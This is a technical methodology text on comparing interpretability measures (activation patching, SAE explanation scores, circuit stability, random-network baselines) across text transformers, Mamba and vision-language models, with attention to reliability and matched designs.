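A correlation is computed across a set of units. In a survey, the units are people, who answer items and belong to groups. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean, so the choice of unit needs as much care as the choice of method.

One option is to treat model components as survey respondents and prompts as survey items. An attention head's response to a landmark question is its patching effect for that question, and the groups being compared are text and pictures, or two architectures. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads supplies 1,024 respondents, enough to fit a factor model to a single pair of networks. The heads don't need to be paired across networks, just as survey respondents don't need to be paired across countries. The items do have to match, so both groups must get the same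 question about the Eiffel Tower. Heads are not independent, because later heads work on the output of earlier ones, and standard errors that ignore this will usually be too small. The result also applies only to the two networks tested, however many heads they have, and not to transformers and recurrent models in general.

Treating models as respondents and tasks as items permits conclusions about whole architectures, but it requires many models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, assembled 162, including 99 convolutional models, 51 transformers and only 3 hybrids. Because related models resemble one another, Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, resampled whole families when they calculated uncertainty. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which used 17 models, argues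 that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis. Few recurrent image-and-text models exist, so comparing them with transformers requires, for now, using components as respondents.

### A table of correspondences

The researcher also has to decide which part of one model corresponds to which part of another, and write this down before seeing any scores.

| In a text transformer | Elsewhere | What to settle beforehand |
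|---|---|---|
| Token | Image patch, audio frame, time window | Which region holds the object, and how many tokens the whole input takes |
| Layer number | Relative depth (layer ℓ of L becomes ℓ/L) | Whether the layers of a separate image encoder count |
| Stored keys and values | Recurrent state | Whether to replace one token's trace or the summary of everything so far |
| MLP | No separate module in Mamba | Whether to compare whole blocks or report no counterpart |
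| SAE dictionary | SAE dictionary | Equal numbers of features, trained on activations of equal length |
| Logit of the answer | Similarity score, forecast, motor command | Which two outputs to contrast, and in what unit |

Settling these beforehand matters because a later choice can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compares how many SAE features track the state of the market in Mamba and in a transformer. The first version reported 283 features for Mamba and 170 for the transformer, but the researchers withdrew these figures because the two dictionaries had different dimensions. With matched dictionaries, the counts were 115 and 20, which raised the ratio from about 1.7 to almost 6. The researchers now present the difference as purely descriptive and do not claim that either architecture is better.

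Token counts can shift in the same way. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) replaces the usual image encoder of a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, with encoders based on state-space layers. The last stage of one such encoder gives 49 tokens for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a transformer with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Replacing one token therefore changes four times as large a share of the picture's tokens in the state-space encoder as in the transformer. The researchers consider the encoder's second-to-last stage the fairer comparison.

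Matching layers by relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 with layer 32 of 64, is a working assumption that holds only if both networks have done comparable work by then. Even within one network, text and pictures can be at different stages of processing in the same layer. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models align image tokens with the corresponding text only in later layers. Copying these later image activations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. Comparisons of text with pictures should therefore cover all layers, not one layer chosen from the text results.

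Outputs differ in their units. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, but a temperature forecast has no rival answer until the researcher supplies a second input, and a motor command is a list of numbers. One solution is to measure how far the patch moves the output along the line from the corrupted output c to the clean output k. If p is the patched output, then

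effect = (p − c)·(k − c) / ‖k − c‖².

For a single number, this formula reduces to the normalised effect used for text. For a robot arm, it ignores sideways movement, which a bad patch may cause. The formula puts both results on the same range, but half the distance between two arm positions does not necessarily represent the same contribution as half a logit difference.

Some parts of one model have no counterpart in the other. This is a failure at the configural level, because the two models don't have the same set of indicators. Entering a zero for Mamba's missing MLPs would be wrong, since it would imply that they exist and contribute nothing. The researcher can report that no comparison is possible, or compare a coarser unit that both models have, such as the whole block. The coarser unit changes the construct, so the statement of what is measured has to change too. Nikankin and colleagues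 found that a word in a list has no single matching patch in a picture, so for this part of the prompt they compared only which heads and neurons were active in the circuit, and ignored the positions where they were active. Their result for this part therefore applies to components regardless of position.

Mahner and colleagues compared models without matching their neurons. They showed every model the same 22,248 pictures, recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair of pictures, and compared the resulting tables of similarities. This method can include any model that accepts the pictures, although the researchers still had to choose a layer. It can measure what models represent, but not which parts of a model contribute to an answer.

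### Separating architecture from everything else

If a patching score is lower in an image network than in a text transformer, several differences could explain the gap. The image network may be convolutional, it was trained on pictures, and it was probably trained to name objects rather than predict the next token. The input also changed from text to pictures. The same problem arises between models that take the same kind of input. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes that published comparisons of Mamba and transformer versions matched size but not training.

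The training objective can matter more than the architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) crosses three training objectives with two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer, and finds that the objective is the main influence on how consistently models resemble one another. Someone comparing a convolutional network trained on labels with a transformer trained on captions could easily mistake an effect of the captions for an effect of the architecture. Comparing models that differ in only one respect avoids this mistake. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks that predict molecular properties, includes pairs with identical architecture but different training targets, so architecture cannot explain a difference within a pair.

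The best starting point for comparing modalities is a single vision-language model that receives the same question about a picture and about its text equivalent, because the weights and training history are the same in both cases. Nikankin and colleagues built five such tasks. In one, the model has to name the country of a landmark that it either sees or reads about. For each version of a task, they used a fast approximation to patching to find the smallest circuit that accounted for over 80% of performance. They then measured the overlap between the two circuits on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity. Across three transformer-based models, overlap was close to zero at the positions of the picture or its text equivalent. It averaged 0.12 at the positions of the question, although the wording was nearly the same in both versions, and 0.38 at the final position, where the answer forms.

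When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the text and picture circuits, or the answer parts, performance hardly changed, so different heads were doing interchangeable work. Swapping the parts that process the picture or text reduced performance sharply. A researcher who matched components by index would conclude that text and pictures use different mechanisms at all three stages. For two of them, the result therefore depends on whether "the same part" means the same index or the same function, which is another reason to settle the meaning in advance.

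The two versions still differ in more than the input channel, because the model has to recognise the landmark in a photograph but not when given its name. Their arithmetic task, in which the picture shows the written sum on a white background, suggests a remedy. The landmark task could add a third version, a picture of the written name. The typed and pictured names would differ in input channel, and the pictured name and the photograph would differ mainly in the need to recognise a building.

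The second step is to repeat the experiment in another architecture. *Shaking Up VLMs* (2024) offers a suitable pair, Pythia-VL (a transformer) and Mamba-VL, in three sizes. Both use the same frozen image encoder and language models trained on the same text collection, and the researchers trained both on the same image data in the same order with the same settings. The match isn't perfect. Mamba has no parameters for position, so the researchers added separator tokens to mark the edges of the image and the ends of its rows. The larger pair in *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) also shares an image encoder, but it compares a hybrid with Llama models whose language training was separate, so it controls for fewer differences.

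With invented patching scores for a middle stage, the crossed design looks like this:

| | Landmark named | Landmark shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-VL | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mamba-VL | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the first row, switching from name to picture lowers the score by 0.15 with the network held constant. In the first column, switching from transformer to Mamba lowers it by 0.10 with the input and training held nearly constant. Switching from name to picture in Mamba-VL lowers the score by 0.30, which is 0.15 more than in Pythia-VL. This extra loss is the interaction. It shows that the effect of modality on the score depends on the architecture, but not whether the contributions themselves differ. Someone who tested only a transformer on names and a Mamba model on pictures would find a gap of 0.40 and couldn't tell how much of it came from modality, architecture or their interaction.

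The researcher should also match the models' task performance, because it enters the denominator of the patching score. At the largest size, the two models score within about a point of each other on general questions about pictures, but Pythia-VL leads 76 to 71 on a test of locating a described object, so general questions are the better choice. The researcher should keep only landmarks that both models get right in every version.

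To also separate the effects of the objective or starting weights, the design must vary them independently of architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) tests several architectures on the same logical concepts, presented either as four binary digits or as images. After 200 training steps, the performance of randomly initialised networks differed considerably between architectures and formats. Networks that started with weights learned from similar tasks performed about equally well across both. The size of the effect of architecture can therefore depend on the starting weights.

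Researchers who train their own pairs also have to check that starting point. In one experiment in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), two versions of a network used the same random seed, but 53 of their 140 shared weight arrays began with different values because the software drew random numbers in a different order. After the researchers copied the shared values across, the estimated interaction between architecture and training data changed from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero. An interaction like the 0.15 above would need the same check, and preferably several training runs per architecture.

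## Checking that the score is reliable and beats a random network

The interaction of 0.15 in the invented example with Pythia-VL and Mamba-VL is a difference between two differences, so its error combines the errors of all four scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10, and a new set of landmarks could easily reduce it to zero. Before comparing two models, a researcher therefore needs to know how much a score varies across repeated measurements of the same model.

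### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose an observed score is the sum of a stable part, which is its average over many repetitions, and an error that changes every time. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part:

R = σ²_stable / (σ²_stable + σ²_error).

If the stable patching effects of a network's attention heads and the errors both have a variance of 0.04, R is 0.5. In a second network whose heads differ less, with a stable variance of 0.01, the same error variance gives an R of 0.2. R therefore has to be estimated separately for each model. A score with a high R is repeatable, but it may still measure the wrong construct.

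A low R weakens every correlation the score enters. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance between two scores, but they increase both variances, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x R_y).

Two scores that measure exactly the same thing have a true correlation of 1. If each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation is only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that they measure different things.

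Differences in reliability can also look like differences between architectures. Suppose the patching score of a stage has a true correlation of 0.8 with the accuracy lost when that stage is damaged, in both a transformer and Mamba. If both measures have a reliability of 0.9 in the transformer, the observed correlation there is 0.72. If patching has a reliability of only 0.4 in Mamba and the other measure stays at 0.9, the observed correlation there is 0.48, and the evidence that patching measures the same construct in Mamba appears weaker. Dividing 0.48 by √(0.4 × 0.9) recovers 0.8, but this correction is sensitive to errors in the reliability estimates. If the researcher had underestimated patching's reliability in Mamba as 0.2, the corrected correlation would be 1.13, which is impossible.

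### Explanation scores for SAE features

Once a language model has described an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most, a second model can use the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. The explanation score is the accuracy of these predictions, and it has several versions. Simulation measures the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. In detection, the second model predicts which texts activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept.

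van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far these scores repeat for about 250 features each in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one step of the procedure at a time, using four collections of text (corpora), five random draws of ten example texts from a feature's top hundred, two models to write the descriptions, and three paraphrases of each description. The same model did all the scoring. For each change, they computed an intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability as the share of variance that lies between features and not between repeated scores of the same feature. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

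| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

An estimate at or below zero means that scores vary no more between features than between repeated scorings of one feature. Rewording a description hardly changes the scores, except for fuzzing, but drawing another ten texts changes them greatly. By the attenuation formula, detection and fuzzing scores from separate draws on Pythia could correlate at no more than √(0.18 × 0.35) ≈ 0.25, even if both measured the same property. Checking that the descriptions agree wouldn't reveal this instability. For one feature, five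 draws produced nearly identical descriptions, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Low reliability across corpora is less clearly a fault, because a feature that responds to legal language may really behave differently on source code. But the scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections, so specialisation is a less convincing explanation there.

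The result for draws needs some caution. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws, although van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. Random sampling should move an average over some 240 features by only about 0.02. The first four draws also ranked in the same order on both models, so the draws probably differed in some systematic way. This kind of ICC counts a shift common to all features as error, but such a shift cannot explain the whole result because it would not change how the features rank. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would.

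The same study compared three SAE designs, which it calls architectures, though the underlying network stays the same. Of the variance due to corpus, draw, describing model, wording and SAE design, design accounted for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. These shares depend on the conditions the researchers chose, and source code may differ more from web text than one SAE design does from another. Still, if two papers used different texts, a difference between their scores is weak evidence about their SAEs, and would be no stronger evidence about their networks if one had studied a transformer and the other Mamba.

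### Circuits from resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines the variance of activation patching and of the circuits researchers derive from it. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection between components varied across prompts, with a standard deviation typically about half its mean. When a fast approximation used gradients instead of patching to calculate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

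This spread is partly real, because a connection may matter for some prompts and not for others. The average can still be useful. With 100 independent prompts, its standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. The larger problem is choosing the circuit by applying a cut-off to the averages, because a small error can move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

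Méloux and colleagues tested this with bootstrap resampling, which builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original. They repeated the search on 100 such datasets for three text tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.56 for the resampled datasets, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. It was 0.79 for new datasets from the same generators and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The lower figure for resampling is puzzling, because resampling a dataset should change the result about as much as drawing a new one of the same size. The paraphrase figure also leaves out one of the three tasks. The order of the three figures is therefore less reliable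 than the finding that circuits change when only the sample of prompts changes.

Changing the settings can have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the gradient method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only 3 connections, yet their answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts. Two searches may therefore find different mechanisms even when their circuits reproduce the model's answers equally well.

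Circuits in the Llama models also varied more than those in GPT-2 Small, so a comparison between networks needs to measure how much circuits overlap within each one. An overlap of 0.5 between a text circuit and a picture circuit indicates a real difference if two samples of text prompts give circuits that overlap by 0.95, but not if those two circuits also overlap by only 0.5.

### Features that disappear with another seed

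SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

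On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning that they recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable features because they are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words far more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

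An unstable feature may still belong to a reproducible subspace, just as two people can draw different axes on the same tabletop. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. In an artificial dataset, they placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined 20 more to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

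In GPT-2, the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features effectively span about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier that recognised unstable features by their direction is better evidence, because it worked almost as well on an SAE from another seed. The researchers acknowledge that this supports one mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism produces every unstable feature.

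The share of unstable features also depends on the SAE. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased it from 5% to 12%. An older design with a penalty on feature strengths had almost none, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training didn't solve the problem, since the share levelled off at about 8%. Any match between the features of two networks, including those from audio SAEs, therefore needs to be compared with the match between two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds.

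### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A score can be reliable without reflecting anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on randomised copies of those models. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. In another control, each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so tokens had no consistent representation.

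Trained and random models often had similar fuzzing scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing had poor reliability for single features, but Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, which can be much more precise. Detection also gave similar curves.

Random networks can score well because they still transform the same word in a consistent way. A feature that responds only to "Tower" is easy to describe correctly, whether or not the network has learned anything about towers. So Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, this diversity increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

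Recurrence across seeds also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although detection scores could still be high. This is the most useful of these results for choosing a score, but it comes from one small transformer and needs repeating on image and recurrent networks.

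In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and instead made part of the SAE random as a baseline, to test whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for explanations, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same design. In a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the ordinary SAE.

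The results show that a high score alone is poor evidence of learned features, because partly random SAEs can come close to it. They don't support the researchers' stronger conclusion that these baselines match trained SAEs. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases don't show that the two are equal. The soft-frozen SAE can also still learn a good deal, since a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. With the decoder completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.56.

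| Score | Trained or random network | Ordinary or partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Often similar, especially in larger models | Close to the soft-frozen version; much lower with a frozen encoder |
| Reconstruction | Often similar | Ordinary SAE better in every comparison |
| Variety of tokens per feature | Separates them in later layers | No result |
| Recurrence across seeds | Separates them clearly | No result |
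| Probing with one feature | No result | Ordinary SAE better in most comparisons |
| Editing one fact | No result | Ordinary SAE better in most comparisons |

For some scores, a random network is a misleading baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes targeted probe perturbation, which uses one probe for each class, such as each profession in a set of biographies, and sets the SAE features most relevant to one class to zero. The score is high if that class's probe loses accuracy and the other probes don't. A random network could score well, perhaps better than a trained one. If its features respond to single words, removing the feature for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy without affecting the others. A trained network may use one medical feature for both nurses and surgeons, so removing it would lower the accuracy of both probes. A higher score for the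 random network would then reflect differences in vocabulary, not a better representation of professions.

A random network is a poor baseline for activation patching. It has no systematic preference for "Paris" over "Rome", so the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, and calculating the normalised effect means dividing by almost zero. A better baseline uses the trained network and overwrites an activation in the Colosseum prompt with one from a prompt about the Trevi Fountain, which is also in Rome. If this moves the output towards "Paris" as far as the Eiffel Tower's activation does, the patch is only disturbing the model. For probes, a random network is still useful alongside controls with random labels, because it shows how much a probe can read from the input words alone.

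### How often to repeat, and when to stop

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw first, because it is cheap and often causes the most instability. They accept an ICC of 0.5 as a minimum and regard 0.75 as good. For comparisons between models, 0.75 is the better target, since scores with a reliability of 0.5 would limit a perfect correlation to 0.5.

Averaging repetitions raises reliability. If one measurement has reliability r and the errors are independent, the number of measurements needed for a target R is

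n = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)].

To reach a reliability of 0.75, a researcher needs to average 3 measurements if r is 0.5, 6 if it is 0.35, and 14 if it is 0.18. If r is zero, no number of measurements is enough. Averaging also cannot remove an error that every measurement shares, such as a bias in the model that does all the scoring.

How much reliability a study needs depends on its claim. Selecting individual features, or correlating scores across attention heads, requires a high R. Comparing two averages requires a small standard error, which a study may achieve with many features even if each feature's score is unreliable. A workable procedure for either case is as follows:

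1. List the choices that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the seed, the draw of examples and the wording of a description. Keep them apart from choices that may change the true value, such as the corpus or the kind of landmark.
2. In a pilot, repeat the measurement five times for each choice on the first list, changing one at a time and treating each model separately. Calculate the ICC with its interval, and use the formula to set the number of repetitions for the main study.
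3. Resample the prompts at least 100 times. This costs little if the researcher has saved the patching effect for every prompt. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
4. Train about five SAEs per network to estimate what share of features recurs. Classifying individual features takes many more, because a feature that recurs half the time will still appear in all four other runs one time in sixteen.
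5. Run the whole procedure on at least three random networks whose weights have the same scale as the trained ones, or use a suitable baseline within the trained network. The trained network's score should exceed the baseline by more than the variation between repetitions.

For claims about individual units, the researcher can stop when the reliability is at least 0.75 in every model. For claims about averages, the researcher can stop when the standard error is at most half the smallest difference of interest. For the interaction of 0.15, the standard error must fall from 0.10 to 0.075, which takes about 1.8 times as many independent repetitions of each of the four scores. If the ICC's interval still includes zero after the planned repetitions, or the trained network doesn't beat its baseline, the researcher should choose another score before comparing architectures.

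## Moving activation patching from text to images and recurrent models

To use activation patching on a model that processes images or has recurrent layers, a researcher has to make five choices again: how to corrupt the input, which activation to overwrite, how many neighbouring layers to overwrite together, which output to score, and what to divide the score by. Each choice can change the result even on a single text model. If a score changes between text and images, any of the five choices could be the cause.

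### How much the settings matter in text

Zhang and Nanda measured these effects on text transformers. One can alter a prompt by swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, or by keeping the words and adding random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the peak patching effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

Noise can also break the mechanism that the patch is supposed to reveal. GPT-2 Small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the right name. On ordinary sentences, these heads put 58% of their attention on "Mary". After noise was added to the second "John", they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer the copying, the answer recovered completely after a swap but only about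 halfway after noise. They therefore recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists. Results from one method can't be converted into results from the other by a constant factor, because in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak.

Patching several layers together also raises the score. With windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. Some layers in a window may only work jointly, and patching the whole window also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them.

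The choice between probability and logit difference matters most for components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already pushed the answer's probability down to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, so a harmful component's effect is hard to see, whereas the logit difference can keep falling. Using probability also made the last token of a landmark's name look more important, with effects 4.33 times those at the name's middle tokens, compared with 1.22 times using the logit difference.

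### From a noisy name to a reworded question

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to apply activation patching to images. It studied LLaVA, in which an image encoder turns an image into 576 tokens that the language model reads before the question. In text, researchers had usually added noise to fewer than five tokens. In LLaVA, the noise had to cover all 576 image tokens and the words that refer to the image. Restoring activations then failed to recover the answer, even in windows of ten layers.

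Some layers may still matter despite this null result. Each patch restored only one token position and left hundreds of noisy tokens in place, and the model may have been too badly damaged for any local repair to work.

They solved this by keeping the image fixed and changing the question. For a photo of the Space Needle, the clean question is "Which city is this building located in?" The corrupted question replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needs the photo to answer. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

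With this method, MLP layers 1 to 4 mattered in LLaVA, while layers 4 to 7 mattered in a text-only model with the same language backbone. The text-only model got the same questions with the names written out. Patching a single layer was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, but the text-only model needed a window of five layers. Basu and colleagues concluded that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers and draw on less stored knowledge.

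The two models received different contrasts. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. In the text model, corruption affects the name, so the runs differ in the landmark. In LLaVA, both runs contain the same photo but differ in whether the question refers to it. Because the photo comes before the question and the model processes tokens from left to right, the activations at the image tokens are identical in both runs. Patching them therefore changes nothing in any layer, even if the model depends on them heavily.

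The method can only find where the words "this building" take effect. Restoring them early may be enough because the photo was present throughout, and every later layer can then use it. That would produce an effect in layers 1 to 4 even if those layers stored no facts about buildings. The finding may well be correct for this contrast, but "1 to 4" and "4 to 7" describe different constructs.

Basu and colleagues have further evidence for early storage. They corrected about 450 wrong answers by editing the weights of one early MLP layer, which raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82. But edits to middle and late layers also had some success, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact.

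The comparison of window sizes has a problem of its own, because the score was a raw difference in probability. Suppose corruption lowers the right answer's probability by 0.8 in LLaVA and by 0.3 in the text model. Restoring a quarter of the loss gives effects of 0.20 and 0.075, and only the first might stand out on a plot. The text model would then seem to need a wider window although its layers restore the same share. (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also defines its patching effect for robot policies as a raw difference.)

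A closer match to the text experiment would keep the words "this building" and swap the photo of the Space Needle for one of the Taj Mahal. The two runs would then differ in the landmark, as they do in text, and patching the image tokens could have an effect.

### Single image tokens and the objects they cover

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted the picture and restored one token at a time inside the image encoder. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and used this score to calculate the normalised effect. Each picture came with a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and a box around the object the phrase described. If the effect measures how much the model relies on a part of the picture, tokens inside the box should tend to have larger effects.

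Over 100 samples, a token's effect barely correlated with its overlap with the box around the object (0.062). In the five larger models that Kumar S and colleagues tested repeatedly, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. They conclude that the models may rely on visual information spread well beyond the object.

Noise in the scores is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation. Even if the effects had a reliability of only 0.25, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.062 to only 0.12. The measure of overlap is a more serious problem. It divides the area the patch and box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores just 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues treat a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as mostly off target, but its patch could be entirely inside the box. Pooling pictures with boxes of different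 sizes weakens the correlation further. The share of the patch that falls inside the box would be a better measure.

Attention also moves information between patches, so by the middle of the encoder a token over the sky may carry information about the lady. The correlation of 0.06 can't show a difference between images and text until someone calculates the equivalent correlation for text. Patching effects in text transformers concentrate on the last token of a name and, in later layers, on the last token of the prompt, so the correlation between the effect and whether a token belongs to the name, taken over all layers and tokens, might be low there too.

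In the same study, Kumar S and colleagues varied only the corruption, using blur and a form of noise taken from diffusion models (DDPM). They reported the largest effect among the top-ranked tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Corruption | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion noise | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.54 ± 0.38 |
| Blur | 0.64 ± 0.003 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |

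LLaVA-1.5 has a larger effect than Qwen-2.5 with noise and a smaller one with blur. The difference is 0.41 under noise and 0.17 under blur, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.03 if the runs are independent. The order under blur is therefore clear, and the order of the averages under noise is fairly likely to hold. But individual noise runs vary so much that if we compared one from each model, Qwen-2.5 would have the larger effect about one time in five. Random variation also tends to raise a maximum, which may have inflated both figures in the first row.

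These results support the claim that the ranking of the two models depends on the corruption, but they can't show which model relies more on its most important token. Someone who had used only one of the two corruptions would have reported a difference between the models with no sign that it depended on that choice.

### When restoring the picture stops helping

The same amount of blur may lower one model's score more than another's. Dividing by the gap between clean and corrupted scores corrects for this only if patching effects grow in proportion to that gap. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy loss across models before patching. For each of seven models, they chose the mildest blur, noise or darkening they tested that lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. They kept the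 questions that the model answered correctly with the clean photo and incorrectly with the degraded one. Then they ran the model on the degraded photo, replaced every image token in one layer with its clean value, and counted how often the model then answered correctly.

If R(ℓ) is the share of answers that return after a patch in layer ℓ, and R(in) is the share after a patch at the entrance to the language model, the normalised curve is

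S(ℓ) = R(ℓ) / R(in).

The repair limit is the first point at which S falls below 0.5. Patches in the first layer restored 92 to 100% of the answers, and patches in the last layer tested restored at most 2%. Within a model, changing the type of degradation moved the limit by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. That is much steadier than the maximum effects in the table above. However, this study matched the damage, patched the whole picture and measured a location instead of a size, and it is unclear which of these differences made the result stable.

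Patching the whole image also avoids a problem with token counts. When Bhutani and colleagues restored only the highest-ranked tokens entering the language model, about 11 tokens were enough to reach half of the full effect in LLaVA, and about 5 in Qwen3.5. But LLaVA has 576 image tokens and Qwen3.5 typically has 70, so these are about 2% and 8% of the image tokens. LLaVA's useful information is therefore less concentrated than Qwen3.5's by token count but more concentrated by share.

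The repair limits can be used to test whether layers in different models can be matched by relative depth. The limit came 30% of the way through LLaVA, 51% through Qwen2-VL and 60% through Gemma 4. Predicting each model's limit from the other six, assuming it falls at the same relative depth in every model, gives an average error of 3.65 layers.

Bhutani and colleagues reduced this error to 1.53 layers with a separate experiment on clean photos. They replaced the image tokens with those of a plain grey picture, one layer at a time, and found the layer from which half of the picture-dependent answers survived. The repair limit usually came somewhat later. To predict a model's limit, they took the average delay in the other six models, as a share of depth, and added it to that model's own grey-picture result. For LLaVA, they added a delay of 3.3 layers to a grey-picture result of 9.25 and predicted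 a limit of 12.6. This was one of the poorer predictions, as the observed limit was 9.5. For Mistral 3.1, they predicted 14.9 and observed 15.0.

The size of the improvement is uncertain with only seven models, and an interval based on leaving out one model at a time runs from 0.05 to 4.18 layers. The method also did better on a second test, GQA, with an error of 1.53 layers compared with 3.08 for relative depth. But when the researchers defined the limit by a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the method did slightly worse than relative depth on GQA.

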